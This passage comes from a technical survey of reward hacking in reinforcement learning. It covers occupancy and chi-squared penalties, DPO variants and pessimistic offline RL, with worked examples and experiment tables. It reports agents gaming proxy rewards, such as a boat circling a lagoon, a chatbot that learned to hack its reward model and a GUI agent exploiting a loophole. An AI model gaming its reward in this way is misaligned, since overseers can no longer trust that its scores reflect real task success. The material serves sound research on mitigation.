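1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The mismatch, (proxy) − r × (true), then has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a distribution at divergence χ² changes the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(vχ²). Under the agent's occupancy measure, the average mismatch is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
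3. That average is also the rescaled proxy gain minus r times the rescaled true gain. Rearranging gives the bound.

Designers can't maximise the true gain, but they can maximise the right-hand side. Multiplying it by rσ_proxy and dropping the constants leaves

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²).

A weaker correlation calls for a heavier penalty. The proxy gain is at most σ_proxy√χ², so the bound can never guarantee more than √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r standard deviations of true reward. Despite the factor 1/r in the bound, this maximum shrinks as the correlation weakens, from 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9 to 0.20√χ² for r = 0.39.

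### The chi-squared penalty in the four-action example

The four-action example has a single state, so occupancies are action probabilities. Under the demonstrator, σ_proxy is 0.721, σ_true is 0.954 and r is 0.386. The two rewards agree on A, B and C, so D alone lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.386, even though the demonstrator picks it only once in a thousand choices. The formula gives λ = 0.721 × 0.923 = 0.665.

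Suppose the agent scales each action's probability up or down in proportion to how far its proxy reward is from the average, and continues until A's probability reaches zero. It then picks B 59.2% of the time, C 39.0% and D 1.8%. The chi-squared divergence is 2.02 and the proxy gain is 1.026, so the guaranteed gain in true reward is

(0.954/0.386) × [1.026/0.721 − 0.923 × √2.02] = 0.27.

The actual gain is 0.52. Maximising the penalised objective with different weights gives:

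| λ | Chance of D | Proxy reward | True reward | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.721 | 0.1% | 1.507 | 1.477 | 0 |
| Just below 0.721 | 1.8% | 2.53 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| 0.665 (from the formula) | 2.0% | 2.56 | 1.98 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 2.75 | 1.84 | 3.24 |
| 0.4 | 6.2% | 3.30 | 1.45 | 9.4 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 3.78 | 0.42 | 19.5 |
| Below 0.22 | 100% | 10 | −20 | 999 |

The best KL penalty raises the true reward by only 0.018, to 1.495. The chi-squared penalty does better because the probability ratio rises linearly with the proxy reward instead of exponentially. At its best setting, B becomes about twice as likely as under the demonstrator, C four times and D 18 times. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 achieves a higher true reward than either penalty, at 2.77.

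The bound concerns average reward, so it allows an agent to pick D 18 times as often as the demonstrator if gains elsewhere make up for it. That is a bad trade-off if D is a catastrophe that is worse than the designers estimated. The bound also requires a positive correlation, and the correlation would be negative if D's proxy reward were above about 22.

### What the bound leaves open

An agent that copies the reference policy has a bound of zero, so one that truly maximises the bound can't do worse than the reference policy, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound. In these problems, some of the variation in reward comes from states whose frequency the agent can't change. When the problem is a single decision in a single state,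 a small shift towards actions with above-average proxy rewards always gives a positive bound.

The bound is also conservative. Always picking C gains 1.52 in true reward, but the bound allows for a loss of 1.76. If the agent reaches a state that the reference policy never visits, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

Designers also need to know r, which depends on the true reward. Suppose they judge 1,000 of the demonstrator's choices by hand. There is a 37% chance that none of these choices is D, in which case the two rewards match perfectly on the sample. The designers would then estimate r as 1 and set λ to zero, and the agent would always pick D.

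Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, get more out of the same assumption. They look for the policy with the best worst case over every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. Writing g for the proxy gain divided by σ_proxy, they prove that

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

The penalty now applies only to the part of the departure that the proxy reward doesn't account for. The agent that picked B, C and D in the proportions above changed its probabilities strictly in line with the proxy, so g² equals χ² and the penalty is zero. Its guaranteed gain is 0.386 × 1.422 × 0.954 = 0.52, which equals its actual gain. Computing the tighter bound still requires knowing r.

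### Why penalties on action choice have no such bound

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choice can't offer a comparable guarantee. Their result covers all f-divergences, including KL and chi-squared, however the penalty is scaled.

This version of their counterexample uses r = 0.5 and a discount factor γ of 0.99. In three-quarters of runs, the proxy equals the true reward and the agent's actions make no difference. The other quarter nearly always start in a healthy state, where the true reward is 1 and the proxy is −1. These runs can move permanently to a sick state, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 1. At each step, the reference policy causes this move with probability 1%, and the agent causes it with probability 2%.

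The sick state's share of discounted time in these runs rises from a half to two-thirds. Averaged over all runs, the agent gains 0.083 in proxy reward and loses 0.083 in true reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.004 nats in the healthy state and zero elsewhere, which averages about 0.0003 nats per step. The KL penalty therefore outweighs the proxy gain only if β is above about 250. With γ = 0.999 and move probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the harm is almost the same, but β would have to exceed about 2,500. In the original case, the occupancy penalty with the weight from the formula is 0.144, which is more than the proxy gain of 0.083, so the agent does better by keeping to the reference policy.

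A given task may well have a coefficient at which an action penalty works, but no coefficient is safe for all tasks with the same correlation. Averaging the divergence over steps is also part of the problem. Summed over the discounted run, the divergence is 0.033 nats, a hundred times the per-step figure, which is another reason to track the total, as Cohen and colleagues advise.

### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

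An agent's action probabilities are easy to read off from its policy, but nobody can write down how often it will visit each state of a complicated simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the difference with a second neural network, the discriminator, a technique that earlier researchers used to make an imitator match a demonstrator's occupancy measure. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

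1. Run the agent and the reference policy for the same number of episodes.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which of the two produced each pair of state and action.
3. Read the log-ratio of the two occupancies, d, from its output. With equal amounts of data, a perfect discriminator's log-odds that a pair came from the agent are exactly d = ln(μ_agent/μ_ref), where μ is the share of time spent on that pair.
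4. Estimate χ² as the average of eᵈ − 1 over the agent's own runs.
5. Replace each proxy reward with (proxy reward) − (λ/√χ²)(eᵈ − 1).
6. Update the agent with PPO on the new rewards.

If a boat-racing agent spent 30% of its time in the lagoon and the reference policy spent 0.1%, the ratio eᵈ there would be 300. The penalty for each step in the lagoon would be 299 times λ/√χ², and the penalty for a step in a place that both visited equally often would be zero.

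The exponential makes the method fragile, so Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the penalty term. When they removed the limit, numerical errors stopped the training, but making it ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. They also discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ².

A weak discriminator is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation gave the discriminator too few updates in each round, so it underestimated the ratio in situations the reference policy never reached, and agents still reached them. More thorough training substantially reduced these visits. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits by any policy, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events.

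### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulators, a chatbot and a small gridworld. In the three simulators, they used behavioural cloning to train the reference policy to imitate the driving model, a standard insulin controller, and a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, respectively. The pandemic proxy again left out the political cost of restrictions. The chatbot had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on a 70-million-parameter reward model, while an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. Its reference policy was trained on the true reward and then took 10% of its actions at random.

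The researchers trained five agents with different random seeds for each penalty and coefficient. The table gives the median true reward at the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
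| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

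Training on the proxy alone was disastrous in every task. Action penalties prevented this, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks they did essentially no better than the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the insulin task, and 84% in the traffic task.

In the pandemic task, the best penalty closed only 21% of the gap. A likely reason is that much better strategies lead to situations that the governments' strategies rarely produced. The best penalty was KL on states rather than the chi-squared penalty that the theory recommends. In the gridworld, two penalised agents beat the one trained on the true reward, so the true-reward row is not a strict upper limit.

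These results use the best of 7 to 14 coefficients for each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that this is impossible in practice, because nobody can observe the true reward during training. The results depend heavily on the coefficient. In traffic, the best coefficient for chi-squared on states and actions gave −1.15 thousand. Halving it gave a median of −1.35 thousand, but with a standard deviation of 30 thousand across seeds, and quartering it gave −54.35 thousand.

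Using the coefficient from the formula would not have guaranteed a good result. In traffic, insulin and the gridworld, the best weight for this penalty was a fifth of σ_proxy, which the formula prescribes only if r is about 0.98. In the insulin task, a weight equal to σ_proxy produced −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand, although this weight should be safe whatever the correlation because it is the largest the formula can give. The theorem assumes exact divergences and an agent that maximises the objective, and neither assumption holds in actual training.

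In the chatbot experiment, chi-squared penalties worked across a wider range of coefficients than KL penalties. Agents trained with chi-squared penalties beat the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients, compared with two of nine for KL. The improvement was small. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the best chi-squared agents won 52.0% to 54.0% of comparisons with the reference policy. The best KL agents won 11.9% to 53.8%, a wide range because one of the five KL agents had learned to hack the reward.

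Liu and colleagues trained agents with their tighter bound on the same five tasks. These agents had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's agents and competitive true rewards. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case reward, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, are more pessimistic about occupancy penalties. In four gridworlds, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the proxy and a policy trained on the true reward. They tested whether any penalty weight λ ranks the third policy above the other two. Such a λ must be large enough to cancel the hack's advantage but small enough that the genuine improvement still outscores the reference policy. When the policies chose actions with probabilities that rose smoothly with estimated value, such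 a λ existed for every seed in one gridworld and for none in the other three. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value except for 5% random moves, it existed for between 0% and 60% of seeds, depending on the gridworld and the divergence.

This test only ranks three fixed policies, and training an agent on the penalised objective can give a different result. In the four-action example, "always C" ranks above both the demonstrator and "always D" at λ = 0.4, but an agent that maximises the objective at that weight picks D 6.2% of the time and does slightly worse than the demonstrator. At λ = 0.665, "always C" ranks below the demonstrator, so the weight fails the test, but the agent gains 0.50. The gridworld results are therefore better evidence that a penalty can block the best policy than that it can't produce a useful one.

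### Chi-squared penalties for learning from preferences

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrived at the chi-squared divergence while working on a different problem, in which the reward is wrong because the data are sparse. They study language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one.

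A common method for such data is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best KL-penalised policy, which implies that

reward = β ln z + constant, where z = π(response)/π_ref(response).

DPO substitutes β ln z for the reward and trains the policy to make the observed preferences likely, without a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues replace ln z with z + ln z, which amounts to penalising both chi-squared and KL divergence. They keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and the substitution then fails.

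This small change greatly limits how far a high reward can raise a response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, the ratio z can reach e^(R/β) under KL but only 1 + R/β with the extra term, up to constant factors. With R = 10 and β = 1, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11. In the four-action example with β = 1, the combined penalty reduces how often the agent picks D from 79% under KL alone to 0.7%, and raises its true reward from −15.4 to 1.57.

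Huang and colleagues' guarantee rests on the same inequality as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. A reward model's average error on another policy's responses is at most about √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as a given good policy therefore grows in proportion to that policy's 1 + χ². For DPO, it grows with the largest value of 1 + χ² among the policies the model could represent. In the four-action example, 1 + χ² is about 10 for "always C" and 1,000 for "always D". The ideal β depends on quantities the designers don't know, but a cruder setting still gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

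They illustrate the difference with four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth ½, half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n). There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which is good. If it does, and β is at most 1/(2 ln n), DPO puts much of its probability on the bad response. It also makes every response in the data less likely than before, a pattern other researchers have seen in practice. With β near 1/√n, the new method does only about 1/√n worse than the decent response. A larger β, around 1/ln n, would prevent DPO's failure in this simple case, but Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate case in which no β works.

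The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the true reward, so it doesn't cover systematic mistakes by the raters.

### Language agents that act over many turns

Laidlaw and colleagues tested only action penalties on the chatbot because occupancy penalties would have been identical to them. Each prompt comes from a fixed dataset and the model responds once, so its responses don't affect which prompts it receives. For KL, the two penalties are the same even if each token counts as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools.

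Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. In the set-up of *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an agent's state includes everything it has written and received so far. This record includes the environment's replies, but the policy does not generate them. The probability of each reply given the state is therefore the same under any two policies, and it cancels from the ratio of their transcript probabilities. The KL divergence over whole transcripts is still a sum of terms for the agent's own tokens alone.

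A penalty on states differs from a penalty on actions when designers define the state as the condition of the outside world, such as the files on a computer. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* bases its reward on this condition, using tests that check the environment at the end of each episode regardless of how the agent got there. Many different transcripts can leave the same files behind, and a penalty on world states would ignore the differences between them. The KL divergence between final states can't exceed the total KL divergence over the transcripts, but it can be far larger than the average per token. An action penalty based on the total may therefore punish harmless changes of wording, while one based on the average may give too little weight to a harmful change such as a deleted database.

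Reward hacking persists in these settings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes training a model in conversation with a simulated user. Earlier replies stay in the conversation, so the reward model could have penalised repeated habits. The trained model still exploited some of the same weaknesses as in single-turn training, for example by stacking several questions in one reply. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents that navigate computer screens earned most of their reward on the final turn. One agent's outputs became much shorter early in training while its reward rose sharply, because it had found a loophole instead of learning which sequence of clicks solved the task. The researchers fixed this by giving the agent a less varied set of actions, not by keeping it close to a demonstrator's behaviour.

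Penalties on states are at least practical for language agents. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises any step that returns an observation the agent has already seen in the same episode, and tests this in a simulated household and an online shop. The penalty is meant to stop agents from revisiting the same states, so it pushes them towards new ones. It might have discouraged the boat from circling its lagoon, but it would not keep an agent in situations that a demonstrator would recognise.

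## Learning from recorded behaviour alone

Unlike most of the agents described so far, an agent in offline reinforcement learning cannot try out its policy during training. It learns only from a fixed record, in which each entry gives a state s, the action a that someone took, the reward r and the next state s′. Developers use offline learning where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in healthcare and driving. Because the data are sparse, offline algorithms keep the agent's behaviour close to the recorded behaviour. Unexpectedly, some of them also produce good behaviour when the recorded rewards are badly wrong.

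### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π afterwards. They train a neural network to bring Q(s, a) close to a target,

r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The record supplies r and s′. But if nobody took the action π(s′) in state s′, the network can only guess its value, and the policy favours actions whose guessed values are high. Suppose a state has ten unrecorded actions, all worth 0, and the guesses have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest guess averages 1.54, and the policy picks that action. An agent that could act would try it, get nothing and lower the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so the mistake remains.

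Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this extrapolation error. The inflated value also enters the target for the previous state, so the error spreads and compounds. If each update adds an error of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total error approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), this can make learning collapse completely.

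### Three ways to be conservative

Fujimoto and Gu's remedy adds a cloning term to TD3, a standard algorithm whose policy outputs a single action π(s). TD3 already trains two value estimates and uses the smaller one, which, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, reduces overestimation. The new version, TD3+BC, maximises the average over the record of

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second favours the recorded action. Q grows with the size of the rewards but the squared distance doesn't, so Fujimoto and Gu set λ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of Q. Multiplying every reward by ten then doesn't change the balance between the two terms.

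"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" tested TD3+BC on 15 datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded runs by simulated robots. D4RL scores give roughly 0 to a random policy and 100 to an expert. TD3+BC scored a total of 979, compared with 595 for behavioural cloning and 764 for conservative Q-learning. It trained in 39 minutes, while conservative Q-learning took more than four hours. Like those of every other offline algorithm examined, its policies were erratic, and a policy with a good average score could do badly in individual episodes. Penalising the squared distance from the recorded actions can also favour an action that no demonstrator took. If drivers swerve left and right around an obstacle equally often, the action closest to both is to drive straight ahead.

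Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. To the usual training error it adds

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions),

which pushes down the values of actions that the policy favours more than the record does. If the usual error is half the mean squared difference from the target, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α[π(a|s)/π_data(a|s) − 1],

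where π_data(a|s) is the frequency of the action in the record. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat CQL as ordinary learning with a penalised reward. In the four-action example with α = 0.01, the value of D falls from 10 to 0.01 for an agent that always picks D, while the value of C falls only from 3 to 2.91 for an agent that always picks C. More data doesn't weaken this penalty, because it depends on how rare D is relative to the other actions.

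Adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC) plans for the worst case. For each candidate policy π, a second network, the critic, looks for the value function f that minimises

average of [f(s, π) − f(s, a)] + β × (average squared error of f against its target).

Here f(s, π) is the average value of the policy's actions and f(s, a) is the value of the recorded action. The critic is trained to make the policy look worse than the recorded behaviour, while the error term keeps it consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions. A small β loosens this constraint and so makes the algorithm more pessimistic. The agent then chooses the policy that scores best when each policy is judged by its own worst-case critic. Copying the recorded behaviour scores zero for any f, so the chosen policy earns at least as much of the recorded reward as the demonstrator did, apart from estimation errors. This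 guarantee covers only the recorded reward, so it is of little use if that reward is a flawed proxy.

### Pessimism as a rule about staying in the record

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with wrong ones. They set every reward to zero, gave each entry a random reward between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. Offline algorithms often learned good policies anyway. Some policies performed better than both the recorded behaviour and a behavioural clone, and a few performed better than agents trained on the true reward.

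Their explanation starts from what pessimism does over a long run. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody gave it:

maximise the return under the recorded reward, subject to never taking a step outside the record.

A step is outside the record if its combination of state and action has zero probability in the data. The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm does well under every reward function that agrees with the record, however low the rewards that function gives elsewhere. One such function gives a large penalty for each step outside the record, so an agent that does nearly as well as possible under it can't take such steps often. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the record a survival instinct, and they prove it for ATAC and several other algorithms, but not for CQL.

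The recorded rewards hardly affect this tendency to stay within the record. If no reward is below −1 and γ is 0.99, staying in the record forever is worth at least −100. An algorithm that values everything outside at −200 will then prefer to stay, even if every recorded reward is −1. Cloning doesn't take into account where an action leads, so a clone may take a recorded action that leads to a state where the record stops.

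### A route past the lava

Li and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a five-by-five grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The record contains 100 identical runs in which the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until the 20 steps are up, and 400 identical runs that end when the agent touches the lava.

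A behavioural clone takes the most common action in each state, so it walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm for small problems, gets the best possible score, 0.92, with the true reward and with each of the three wrong ones.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. It values each recorded action at the average of its reward plus the value of the next state, minus β/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in that state at that step. A state with no recorded action gets a floor value below the worst possible return. The last state of a lava run gets this floor value because the record stops there.

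The negated reward is the hardest case, since reaching the key now earns −1 and reaching the lava earns 1. Without the β penalties, the floor is −2. The route to the key takes nine moves and totals 8 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.92. A lava run of five moves, for example, totals 4 × 0.01 + 1 − 2 = −0.96. The key route scores slightly higher, and a larger β widens the gap by lowering the floor. The wrong rewards are harmless here only because the failed runs stopped early. If the lava runs had continued for all 20 steps, they would have earned about 1.19 under the negated reward, and the agent would have headed for the lava.

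### When the data can stand in for the reward

Li and colleagues call this property of the record a positive data bias. They define it for a set of possible wrong rewards. For each reward in the set, they take the policies that earn the most of it without leaving the record. The data are 1/ε-positively biased for that set if even the worst of these policies has a true return within ε of the best possible. The formal version also allows the policies to miss the optimum or leave the record by a small amount δ, provided the extra loss is at most proportional to δ.

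A record of a perfect demonstrator has an infinite positive bias, because a learner can stay within the recorded behaviour only by acting perfectly. A weaker demonstrator's record can also have a positive bias if someone stops runs when they go wrong. Longer runs are then better, which Li and colleagues call a length bias.

Their theorem states that, for any reward in the set,

(best true return) − (agent's true return) ≤ ε + O(ι),

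where ι shrinks as the algorithm becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows. The discounted probability that the agent has ever left the recorded states is also at most ι. Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as "doubly robust", since it can find a near-optimal policy if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. Both cases also require the record to cover everything the best policy does.

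This theorem relies heavily on its definition, which assumes that any policy that stays in the record and does well on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Designers can't verify that without knowing the true reward. The condition can also fail for a good demonstrator who occasionally does something terrible. In the four-action example, a large record contains D, so an agent can always pick D without leaving the record. With the proxy reward, the gap ε is then 3 − (−20) = 23.

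Deleting D from the record reduces ε to zero, because the proxy then leads to C every time. No quantiliser or penalty did as well in that example. This kind of constraint treats all recorded actions alike, so it doesn't discourage C for being uncommon. Someone has to recognise that D is bad before deleting it, but that may be easier than writing a correct reward.

Li and colleagues tried this kind of filtering on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a safety benchmark. They removed every entry that carried a safety cost and then ran ordinary ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine datasets, one of them exactly at the limit. Specialised safety algorithms, which also learned from the unsafe entries, stayed within it on seven, even when the best algorithm was chosen for each dataset. On all four datasets that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the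 limit.

### Sixteen thousand agents

The main experiments covered 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from another benchmark, Meta-World. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms: ATAC, PSPI, CQL, implicit Q-learning and the decision transformer. PSPI is a pessimistic relative of ATAC. Implicit Q-learning avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions, and the decision transformer predicts the actions that would lead to a requested return. Each D4RL result is an average over ten training runs, with each policy tested over 50 episodes.

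ATAC's scores include both clear successes and clear failures:

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

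The one-legged hopper's task is to move forward quickly, and an episode ends when it falls. The "medium" record comes from a half-trained agent, and its scores rise almost in proportion to run length. Staying close to the recorded behaviour therefore means hopping well, and agents trained with any of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained with the true one. For the halfcheetah, a two-legged runner, falling doesn't end the episode. Every run lasts 1,000 steps, so its length doesn't indicate how well the agent ran. On the medium-expert record, which mixes mediocre and excellent runs, agents trained with wrong rewards did much worse than a clone.

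A robot can also survive without doing the task. In hopper data recorded from a random policy, the robot stayed up for 22 steps on average. ATAC, trained on this data with the negated reward, kept it up for 959 of the 1,000 steps but scored 30.5. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about 31, because the true reward includes one point for each step upright.

Two choices in the experiments helped the agents trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each wrong reward, using the true reward to pick the best of up to four settings, much as Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficients. They also removed the entries in which the hopper or the two-legged walker fell. With those entries included, an agent could have fallen and still kept to the recorded behaviour, so removing them gave the agents some information about what to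 avoid.

Removing the falls doesn't explain ATAC's success on hopper-medium, where ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, still below its scores with all three wrong rewards. But the removal probably does explain some of CQL's failures. On the walker's medium record, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. It scored 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were removed, so the low score with zero rewards is weak evidence that CQL is sensitive to the reward.

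The Meta-World results were mixed. In peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 83% to 92% of the time with wrong rewards and 82% with the true reward, while behavioural cloning succeeded 58% of the time. In drawer opening, ATAC succeeded 35% to 69% of the time with wrong rewards and 72% with the true reward, while cloning succeeded 88% of the time. Li and colleagues had partly created the positive bias in these datasets by ending each successful run with a marker that counts as staying at the goal forever. In the original Meta-World, every run lasts 500 steps, and they note that data with runs of a fixed length generally have no positive bias.

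### More varied data, more need for a good reward

Making offline data as varied as possible, as researchers usually want, can make a wrong reward more harmful. Adding new kinds of behaviour to a record can only enlarge the set of policies that stay inside it. The best of these policies may then be better and the worst may be worse, and the reward determines which of them the algorithm learns. On the hopper's medium-replay record, which contains attempts from many stages of training, ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward, compared with 84.8 on the medium record. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on medium-replay, compared with 91.5 on medium.

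Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, independently found that rewards often make little difference, an effect they had already reported in a 2021 precursor, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They used advantage-weighted regression, which clones recorded actions but gives more weight to those that did better than expected. On hopper-medium, its average return was 1,152 with the true rewards, 1,193 when every reward was replaced by the dataset's average, and 964 when every reward was set to zero. A random policy got 18. If all rewards are zero, no action does better than expected, so the algorithm weights all actions equally and simply clones them.

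In a maze, the reward was essential because the recorded agent travelled between random points, and only the reward specified where to go. Training with the true reward scored 134.6, training with the constant rewards scored 30.5 and 34.5, and a random policy scored 44.8.

Varied data also let an agent do things that nobody demonstrated in full. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes how offline algorithms can combine useful segments from several poor runs. Shin and colleagues used this ability to teach an agent to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although the record contained no complete circuit. They learned the reward from a person's choices between pairs of short clips. In a simpler maze, a policy trained on 10 to 15 comparisons generated from the true reward performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward. A narrow record protects against a bad reward partly by preventing this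 kind of improvement.

### When the record favours the wrong behaviour

Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against the behaviour the designers want, in which case even the right reward would not produce it. Suppose that in the boat race, recording stops as soon as a boat crosses the finish line, but boats circling the lagoon are recorded until time runs out. The correct reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. A pessimistic algorithm assigns −2 to any state where the record stops. It therefore values finishing at 1 − 2 = −1 and circling at 0, so it circles. Marking the finish as a state where the boat can remain forever would fix this.

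Such relabelling doesn't help if the good behaviour is missing from the record. If a cautious operator stopped every run before it reached the safe route to the key, the pessimistic agent would have no reason to try that route, however large the correct reward. The theorem requires the record to cover the best policy, and this one doesn't, so a correct reward isn't enough. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about social prejudice. If the people in a record discriminated by race or gender, an offline agent may continue to do so, and changing the reward labels may not easily correct it.

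### Training on wrong rewards as a test

Li and colleagues suggest training an agent on wrong rewards to find out how much of its performance comes from the data. If J_zero, J_random and J_negated are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards, and J* is an estimate of the best possible return, then

estimated positive bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0).

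A large value means that even the least helpful of the three rewards led to a good policy. With J* set to 100, ATAC's scores give 11.8 for hopper-medium, 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The estimate is infinite for the hopper's expert record, where even the lowest score, 110.7, was above J*.

The test is most useful for benchmarks, where the true reward is available. It can reveal when an algorithm's high score on hopper-medium has little to do with its ability to maximise reward. Designers with only a proxy would have to judge the resulting policies in some other way. They would also have to negate the proxy instead of the true reward, and the test could then miss the danger. In the four-action example, negating the proxy makes A the best action, with a true reward of 1. The test would find nothing worse than A, even if the record contained D and maximising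 the proxy led to it.

### Zero rewards for unlabelled data

Designers can also use wrong rewards deliberately. They often have a large record but only have the resources to label part of it with rewards. Yu and colleagues gave every unlabelled entry the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and trained on the labelled and unlabelled entries together.

If the labelled entries are a random sample of the whole record, giving the unlabelled entries a reward of zero shrinks the average reward of each action by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Otherwise the zeros introduce a bias, which must be weighed against the benefit of the extra data. Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which the loss from wrong labels grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), while the loss from too little data grows with the square of that length. Zero labels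 should therefore help most in long tasks with few labelled entries and many unlabelled ones.

They tested this on the hopper with 10,000 labelled entries and about a million unlabelled ones, using CQL as the underlying algorithm:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | True labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
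| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

The second row resembles Li and colleagues' findings. The labels rank expert behaviour below random behaviour, yet the agent performs almost like an expert, so its skill must have come from the data. The last two rows are failures with different causes. Adding medium data to expert data lowered the score even with true labels, so the zeros didn't cause the drop. Adding random data to medium data raised the score with true labels but lowered it with zeros. Yu and colleagues raised the two scores to 78.1 and 33.2 by using only the unlabelled entries with the highest conservative values.

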